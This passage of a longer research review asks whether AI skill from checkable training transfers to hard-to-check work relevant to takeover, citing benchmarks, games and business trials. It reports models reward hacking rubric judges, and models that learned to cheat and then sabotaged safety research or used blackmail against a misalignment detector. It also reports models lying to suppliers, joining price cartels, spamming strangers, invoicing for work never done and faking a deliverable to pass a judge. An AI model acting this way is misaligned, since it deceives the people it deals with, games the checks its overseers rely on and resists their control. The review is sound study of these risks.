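The bias might favour long answers, flattery, or answers containing claims that they are correct. Training raises the score by whatever route is easiest, so the bias term can grow while quality stays the same or falls.

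In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often the judge used in training gave credit wrongly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they picked out the rubric items that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. They then had three leading models from different companies check the answers against those items, and counted an item as wrongly credited only if all three marked it as unmet.

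With the weak judge, the share of wrongly credited items rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model's score from that judge kept rising, but its score from the three-model panel levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model reached its best result at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the stronger judge, the share of wrongly credited items stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

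The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only half of an item. In the fever example, an answer that listed the danger signs but never said when to go to hospital would get all 5 points. The strong judge made mistakes about a seventh as often, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

Training with a stronger judge did not fix the problem with the rubric itself. Models marking with the rubric still ranked the trained model's answers above the original model's, but models judging without it ranked the original model's higher. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, which encourages a model to add more claims.

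Researchers have proposed several remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some rubric items at each training step, so the model practises against a changing rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign in the model's word probabilities that developers could use to decide when to stop training.

All of this research relied on judges much stronger than the model being trained. A developer of the world's most capable system would have to rely on human experts or on models no better than the one being trained. Christiano worries about this situation, where the people rating a system can no longer tell when it has fooled them.

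### Whether learned cheating spreads

Training can also change what a model is inclined to do. A model that cheats on coding exercises might become more willing to misbehave in other settings, even if it gains no new skill there.

Models have many chances to learn to cheat, because automatic checks have faults too. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of practice environments during one large training run. Some of the environments leaked the answers, for example by leaving the correct repair in a program's saved history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes early experiments in which the model, when asked to repair a fault in a program, would download a newer version and read how other people had fixed it. Xiaomi's developers then had another AI agent attack the practice environments, and kept closing gaps until it could find no more.

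In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in vulnerable coding environments also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims (summarised in Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheats, but it mostly doesn't develop the broader misbehaviour.

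Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They then placed the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour. In another, it could invent a legal violation by a human colleague to gain more influence.

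The models that learned to cheat began misbehaving more in these situations at about the same point in training as they began cheating. Misbehaviour did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes that let the model cheat kept misbehaviour low, and so did inoculation prompts. However, Jose and Stastny note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit from the prompts, so developers can't assume the prompts will work on every model.

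They also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion would have expected it to misbehave less.

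Patel doubts that cheating on exercises would lead to anything like takeover, because no exercise rewards takeover. No exercise in this experiment rewarded blackmail either, yet 24 training steps made misbehaviour of this kind more common. The scenes were short and artificial, though, and the opportunity to misbehave was easy to find. A model that will frame a colleague when the means are readily available may still be unable to carry out a year-long conspiracy.

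### What small models and short training cannot show

Most of the models in the transfer experiments have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading systems. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs on the 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on one machine. The models gave single answers of limited length, without a separate reasoning stage, and did not have to pursue a goal over several days. Leading companies train on a much wider range of tasks for much longer. Greenblatt's expectation is about that kind of training, so these experiments hardly test it.

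The direction of the error is unclear. Larger models might learn more general lessons from the same practice. In Yin and colleagues' data, mathematics training produced a slightly smaller share of the gain from direct practice in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 4-billion-parameter one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Companies also start from models that already converse well, so they can't expect the easy gains that come when a model first learns to finish its answers.

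Short training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. Researchers can test this by giving the model hundreds of tries at a problem before and after training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) did this with 256 tries and found that the trained model solved some problems that the original never had. But it no longer solved others that the original had, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internal workings of models and concluded that training had changed their final outputs more than their internal handling of arithmetic errors. If small experiments mainly bring out existing ability, they provide little evidence about skills that a much longer run might build from nothing.

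The hard-to-check tasks in these studies, such as writing a story, advising a traveller or planning a meal, require judgement, but nobody is trying to deceive the model, a poor answer does no harm, and a judge can read the result in a minute. The steps that matter most to the argument about takeover, such as keeping an ally loyal or choosing when to act, have none of these three advantages. A model could therefore show a high transfer ratio on chat requests and almost no transfer to politics.

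## Benchmarks: progress on checkable and hard-to-check work compared

Small training experiments can't settle how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work in leading models, but anyone can test the models that companies release. If training on checkable tasks builds general skill, newer models should also be better at work that is hard to check. If it builds only narrow skill, they should improve quickly at code and mathematics but little at anything else, unless developers find another way to teach those other skills.

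### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of their progress. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person would need for each task in a large suite, consisting mostly of software tasks. They then have a model attempt the tasks, and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. In a simple form, the curve is

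$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the suite's two-hour tasks. It could not necessarily replace an office worker for two hours, because the worker's tasks may be nothing like those in the suite.

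METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had warned that its previous task suite was unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, so the working-week figure depends on the longer tasks it has since added. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report on the new results, describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

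Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its suite and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR also estimated that correcting errors in the human times could lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%.

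Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much progress they require. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so his correction matters more for the early years of the trend than for recent ones.

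### A twentyfold gap between two kinds of checkable work

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt estimated that models' 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite. He thought that a ratio well over 100 was plausible, and had previously expected a ratio of about 4. He put the horizon on these easy-to-check tasks at between a month and several years.

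METR can score most of its tasks too, so the gap isn't simply between checkable and hard-to-check work. Greenblatt sorts tasks into three tiers by who can check the result. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Tier | Can the developer check it for training? | Can the model check it while working? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaply checked software | Yes | Yes | Rebuild a program so that it matches a working copy |
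| Work that only the developer can readily check | Yes | Not easily | Predict the result of an experiment that somebody has already run |
| Harder-to-check work | Not easily | Not easily | Choose a new direction for research |

In his experience, models do much better at software that is easy to check than at work that only the developer can check. Their performance drops much less between that work and work that is even harder to check.

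He says this is because a check helps at two stages. During training, the developer can use it to reward good attempts. During a real task, the model can write and run its own tests, fix whatever fails and repeat until its budget runs out, so a bad decision does little damage if the next test catches it.

The two explanations predict different results on work that only the developer can check. A model can practise such work with an automatic reward, but it can't reliably tell how well it is doing when it does the work for real. If practice were the main reason for the twentyfold gap, models should do nearly as well on this work as on easily checked software. Greenblatt's ordering suggests that being able to check while working matters more. A system breaking into a network can see whether each step worked, while a system trying to keep a minister loyal might not discover a mistake for months.

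### How good the evidence for the gap is

Much of Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own trials. He wrote a program that organises the work of many AI agents, then gave it two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they roughly matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs, lacked some features and was built on low-quality code.

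He also tried an AI research task that was just as easy to check but involved improving something experts had already optimised. The agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Easy checking is therefore not enough for a very long horizon, even in software. The task must also be one that a model can complete through many small improvements.

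Greenblatt did not name these tasks, so other researchers can't check his estimates. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR built, provides more open evidence. A model receives a program's instructions and a working copy that it can run but not read, and must write a program that behaves identically. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, said on Epoch AI's podcast that models could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines. He guessed that this would take an unassisted engineer several weeks, but called the guess extremely speculative. At the time, no model had completed the hardest tasks, which involved programs of around 100,000 lines.

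The human times are especially uncertain for projects this large. Greenblatt also cites a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He thinks it would take one person about a year, while a reader who disagreed would say only that it replaced more than a month of work. A difference that large between estimates could account for much of a twentyfold gap.

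Another reader suggested that these tasks look long mainly because they are easy to divide up. A project could be given to an unlimited supply of people, each of whom works on it for a few days and then leaves. Somebody rebuilding a program can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, fix that fault and check that nothing else has broken. The next person needs to know very little about the earlier work. The reader thought that if the horizon were measured by how long each person would need to work on the project, it might be a few days or a week, even for projects that would take one person a year.

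Greenblatt broadly agreed but replied that a system with a one-week horizon of this kind might still speed up AI research a lot. The comment also changes what the result implies about takeover. Searching for security flaws is easy to divide among many agents, which can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads. Maintaining a secret alliance for a year is harder to divide, because each new agent would need to know who had been promised what, and a mistake by any of them could expose the others.

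Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software that is easy to check, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days. If a model had the same chance of an irreparable failure in every hour of work, its 50% horizon would be only about 6.6 times its 90% horizon. The much larger predicted ratio suggests that some tasks contain an obstacle the model can't overcome however long it works, and Greenblatt gave a similar explanation. People who commission software can avoid those tasks or help with them, but an AI system attempting a takeover would have to get past every obstacle in its plan.

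### What benchmarks leave out

As Wei noted, benchmarks rarely become popular unless their tasks are easy to score. Epoch AI compares this to "searching under the streetlight", because researchers mostly track progress where it is easiest to see.

A benchmark with too large a share of easily checked tasks overstates time horizons, even if METR measures every task perfectly. Suppose half of all two-hour tasks in real work are clean, with a clear goal and an easy check, and half are fuzzy. If a model completes 80% of the clean tasks and 30% of the fuzzy ones, its true success rate is 55%. But a benchmark in which 90% of the two-hour tasks are clean would show 75%. Longer projects usually involve vaguer goals and more difficult choices, so the bias is probably larger for month-long tasks than for hour-long ones.

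Some researchers propose to collect hard-to-check tasks from ordinary work. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down the job's goal. An AI agent later attempts the job from that copy. Because the engineer has just done the work, they can judge the agent's version in perhaps 5% of the time the job took. This method would still miss work that is hard to judge even after somebody has done it, such as writing a strategy.

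Automatic scoring can also reject good work. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that they could fail a correct fix. But METR compared automatic scores with people's judgement in two experiments and found that the automatic scores were too high in both.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged. Even the four that had passed every test needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average, mostly because they lacked proper tests or documentation. The original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task.

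The later and larger experiment supports Reed's warning about SWE-bench. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a piece of software, review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had previously adopted. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the software.

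On average, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score and was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly. The difference in growth is much less certain than the 24-point gap. When METR looked only at models that were state of the art when released, the difference in growth shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Models were therefore improving by both standards in the experiment. The move from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code, which is harder to score than whether it works. METR does not claim that the gap reflects a lasting limit on ability, because the models had one attempt and, unlike human programmers, no chance to respond to criticism. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models released since.

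Everyday work shows signs of a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Part of the difference may come from the hard-to-check work between writing code and releasing a product, such as deciding what users need. But people may also have started more projects they never intended to release.

Greenblatt estimated in April that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and saw no sign that this gap was growing fast. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, later argued that the gap was growing every month. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon had risen much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. This is better evidence about real work than any benchmark, but it covers only a few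 months. Employees may also give better models vaguer or harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement.

### Progress that a pass mark can hide

METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results confirm that models' judgement lags behind their coding, but they do not show how fast it is improving. Even if every model from the past three years had produced useless designs, the latest model's designs might still have been much closer to being useful than the first's.

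An experiment with twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, shows how this can happen. A researcher asked each model to reproduce part of a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the paper, a judge program had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players took turns revealing pixels, one to help the judge find the right answer and the other to mislead it. The researcher wrote a list of 14 requirements for a correct program and gave each model three attempts.

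From GPT-3.5 onwards, newer models generally met more of the requirements. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when only fully correct programs counted, because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed by that standard. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the game correctly. Later, o1 built a genuine version of the game in one of its three attempts. Some programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked nearly right but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the deceiving player into a helpful one. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded.

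The researcher suggests that models may be making similar progress at choosing research ideas, even if people still reject nearly all the models' ideas. That is possible, but an attempt to reproduce a paper is much easier to score than a research idea, because the paper's results were already known and a list of 14 requirements was enough to separate good attempts from bad ones. The experiment is a good reason to grade hard-to-check work in more detail than "useful" or "useless", but it is only weak evidence that models' judgement is improving.

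Greenblatt thinks that taste, the ability to make good decisions when the right choice isn't obvious, is improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. One explanation he offers is that taste comes mainly from learning to predict text or from direct practice in the same field, and transfers poorly between fields. He was more optimistic in August, when he told Patel that he expected fairly good transfer from training on varied tasks.

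The rate of improvement matters more than the present gap. If models' time horizon on some kind of work were a twentieth of their horizon on easily checked software tasks, and it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's software level in about 16 months. Greenblatt guesses that progress from text prediction is two or three times slower than AI progress overall. At that pace, reaching today's software level would take between two and a half and four years, and the horizon on easily checked work would have grown further by then.

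### What a general factor says about transfer

Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests always put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different types. (Epoch AI's note on methods prints these two figures the other way round.)

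Statisticians describe such patterns with a general factor, the single number for each model that best predicts its scores on all the tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that this factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests. The share depends on which models and tests the researchers include. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the share fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived, but the paper covers only four models from the later period.

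*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to comparing checkable and hard-to-check work. Zhu analysed twelve benchmarks, including four that imitate paid professional work or require a model to complete tasks with software tools. One of the four, GDPval, ranks models on professional tasks an employer might set. If skill at this kind of work had developed separately from skill at academic tests, the four should have formed their own group, but they did not meet the rule Zhu had set in advance for this. A model's average score on the other tests explained 77% of the variation in its scores on these four, and allowing for several separate abilities raised this only to 81%.

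This is good evidence that released models have improved at both kinds of test together. It is much weaker evidence that skill at one kind produced skill at the other, because newer models have better training of every sort. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other, but companies spend more on both every year. If the yearly trend accounts for the same share of the variation in each, the correlation between them is

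$$r = \frac{\text{variation due to the trend}}{\text{variation due to the trend} + \text{all other variation}}$$

A trend that accounted for 73% of the variation in each test would produce a correlation of 0.73 without any transfer at all.

Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by comparing each score with the score expected from the model's release date. The main factor still explained 59.6% of the common variation, down from 74.5%, though the sample was too small to rule out no change. Something other than the date therefore seems to link the scores. It could be transfer or money, since a company that spends heavily on a model can afford more practice of every kind.

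Epoch AI found that, after allowing for general capability, Claude models did relatively well at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents and suggests that better coding does not raise every other skill equally. However, the pattern was only borderline significant, and it concerns models no newer than GPT-5.

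For many kinds of work, it may not matter much why the scores rise together. If companies keep paying to train models in law, accounting and management, models will probably improve at them whether or not coding helps. The cause matters much more for skills that nobody trains or measures, such as keeping fellow conspirators loyal. These should be improving too, without appearing on any benchmark, if the scores rise together because skill at one task transfers to others, but they may hardly have improved if models are getting better at each kind of work through separate training. Correlations between released models fit both explanations. Controlled experiments can tell them apart, but so far they have used only small models.

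## Strategy and long-running work: games, businesses and paid projects

Few benchmarks test the skills that Barak and Edelman, or Reed, would consider essential for a takeover, such as planning over months, dealing with people who have their own aims, and recovering from surprises. Researchers have begun to observe these skills more directly by having AI systems play negotiation games, run shops and do freelance work.

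### Diplomacy and the two halves of Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. The game has no dice and no binding agreements, so players need allies but can lose by trusting one at the wrong moment.

Meta's AI system Cicero learned to play Diplomacy in 2022. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes Cicero as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, joined to planning algorithms. On each turn, the planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages. It then chose Cicero's move and the moves its allies should make, and the language model wrote messages to fit that plan. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It scored more than twice the human average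 and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Strategy can be checked in a game with a winner, such as Diplomacy, because a program can ally with Turkey, play to the end, count its territories, then go back and try allying with Russia instead. This practice can produce strategies that people would reject. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes Diplodocus, a Meta system for a version of the game in which players can't talk. It played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval power. Zijlstra later used some of its ideas in his own games.

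However, an earlier Meta program that had learned only by playing against itself did badly among players that had learned from people. Meta dealt with this by penalising the planner for straying too far from human play, which required records of tens of thousands of human games. Reed's point about missing data therefore applies even to a board game, although here a website had already collected the data.

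Cicero learned to talk by imitating human messages, without any reward for persuading people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them through strategy but struggled with deception and persuasion. This fits Karpathy's view that imitation is weaker than practice. But part of the weakness was deliberate. Zijlstra says Meta tied Cicero's messages to its plans, so Cicero generally did not lie about what it was doing, although it could still break a promise by changing its plan later.

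Cicero shows that a system can win at Diplomacy, a game about alliances, without being especially persuasive. Allies are persuaded partly by the quality of a proposal, because they can see on the board what they would gain from it. A general deciding whether to join a coup can't check the gains in this way.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* provides software that describes the board in text, so ordinary language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Larger models do best. In GameBench, a 2024 set of strategy games that the paper cites, no model matched people, and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play. The Diplomacy result is some evidence of transfer, but it compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how they would do against experienced human players.

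Researchers can also use game results to study negotiation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes using a language model to label the tactics in players' messages, then relating those tactics to success in the game. A developer could reward the tactics associated with winning, and so score negotiation separately from the game's outcome.

### A shopkeeper that could not say no

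In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its task was to make a profit without going bankrupt. Its tools included web search, a notebook and a way to talk to customers over the office chat service (Willison, *Project Vend*).

Claudius lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, though. After this first phase, *Project Vend* concluded that Anthropic would not hire Claudius, but that most of its failures had clear remedies.

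The tungsten sales came from gullibility. Developers train assistants to please the person they are talking to, but a shopkeeper often has to refuse requests. The blazer episode was more like a failure of memory, because the model lost track of the fact that it was an AI.

For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, added software for keeping customer records, and opened shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to the Anthropic text reprinted in MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026). Anthropic also put an AI chief executive above Claudius, and discounts then fell by about 80%, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend's Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that people could still manipulate Claudius and that it still made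 legal mistakes.

Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But tools such as customer records are cheap, and anyone can add them to any model. Because these tools can make up for poor memory, failures caused by forgetting offer less lasting reassurance than failures caused by poor judgement.

### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the shop, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, order stock and set prices. Some suppliers try to exploit it, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

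The table combines that leaderboard with later results and observations from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels when competing with other models |
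| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

In the original Vending-Bench, from early 2025, models forgot orders, misread delivery dates and sometimes drifted into long, irrelevant exchanges. These breakdowns had no clear link to when a model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them. The best models now work at a steady rate all year and stand out by finding good prices. Their planning could still be much better, since Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, four times what Astra made.

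The best score has risen roughly linearly, by about $822 a month. But newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 earned only $5,422. Grok models improved from $35 with Grok 4.3 to over $10,000 with Grok 4.7.

Several models invent evidence when they negotiate. Opus 5.5 once lowered the prices it had agreed with a supplier by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, it quoted discounts that its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched them. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

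Training on the final balance would reinforce lies like these. But Astra earned the most and didn't lie, so a high score on this test doesn't require deception.

### Three days with real money

Real customers have been much harder to win. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue. They had spent about $360 on real transactions, and running them had cost about $2,800.

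Almost every model chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Some worked hard at bad ideas. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained in public. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then invoiced strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers voided the invoices. Switching to invoices was a quick recovery from a setback, but it showed terrible judgement.

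In late 2026, Andon Labs ran a larger experiment with newer models. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each of three models started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The models could not sell by contacting strangers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something customers could not simply get from a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. The figures below come from adding up the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

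| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, and the trial was too short for effort to increase profits. If a developer had used these profits as a training score, the model that sold nothing would have received the largest reward.

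The models may have been inactive because they could think of a promising business but failed to put in the work, which better training or closer supervision might fix. Or they may have had no promising idea, in which case doing nothing was sensible and more effort would only have lost more money. Claude's 11 sales suggest that effort achieves something. But few people could start a profitable business in three days either, so these experiments are weak evidence that the models are worse at it than people.

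### Work that a client would accept

Freelance work allows a fairer comparison because a professional has already done the same job. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three experts compare each AI result with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would find the AI result at least as good.

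When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The rise was not due to the models alone, because the testers had also improved the set-up. They raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

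The early agents failed mostly because of poor execution and carelessness. About 46% of failed projects were of amateur quality, and about 36% were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. A project could fail in more than one way. The critic helps because the working agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. Gullibility hardly comes up, since Scale Labs left out work that involves dealing directly with clients. It also left out work whose results take a long time to judge.

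One failure looks like deliberate cheating. A client wanted a realistic picture made from a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture to go with it.

A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI judges often don't. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human scores for older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, although people had accepted only 6.3%. A developer who trained a model with such a judge would reward convincing fakes, a problem Mahmoud and colleagues observed with medical answers.

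Models do much better on some other tests of professional work. The top score is 75.5% on Mercor's own *APEX Benchmarks*, which uses tasks in investment banking, law and consulting that take people several hours. Brand and Burnham (2026) review three such tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. Hong (2026) supports this warning in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them lead its index of general capability.

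### Whether this work is catching up

METR's time horizon, which rests mostly on checkable software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. Growing at $822 a month, the best Vending-Bench balance would take about 19 months to double. The comparison is unfair to the models running the vending business, though, because a single machine can sell only so much, however well a model runs it.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index has doubled roughly every three months, slightly faster than METR's time horizon. But a success rate that starts near zero can double several times while most projects still fail. The odds of success rose about sevenfold between the first result and Fable 5's. Another sevenfold rise in the odds would bring the success rate to about 58%, and would matter far more than the first. This projection assumes that the remaining projects are no harder to learn than those models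 have already mastered.

METR's method can't settle the question, because a time horizon measured in hours would mean little when models do no worse on projects that took the freelancers longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly.

Progress therefore seems fast where a model delivers a finished product that someone can compare with a good example. It is slower or harder to detect where the model must get strangers to pay for something. The business experiments are too few and too short to show a trend.

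### How far a shop resembles a conspiracy

Playing Diplomacy is closer to attempting a takeover than running a shop is, because the other players have their own aims and may be lying. But they all know that somebody is trying to conquer the board and accept betrayal as part of the game, whereas a person who discovered a real plot could call the police. Vending-Bench lasts much longer and contains more surprises, but a model that goes bankrupt can start again from the first day.

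The trials with real money are short and small, but they give some evidence about how easily a model is exposed, which matters a lot for a secret plan. Within three days, email providers had blocked one model and a stranger had publicly complained about another. These models made little effort to hide, so a more careful system might last longer, but it would still face people and companies that react in ways no simulation had prepared it for.

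Andon Labs' arena, where rival models run vending machines at the same location, is a small test of whether AI systems keep agreements with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). In later games, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Systems that betray their partners for a higher score would be unreliable conspirators, which supports Patel's doubt that many of them would join the same plot. But each model in the arena has its own score, so these games are a poor guide to what copies of one model would do if they shared an aim.

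## AI research as a test case

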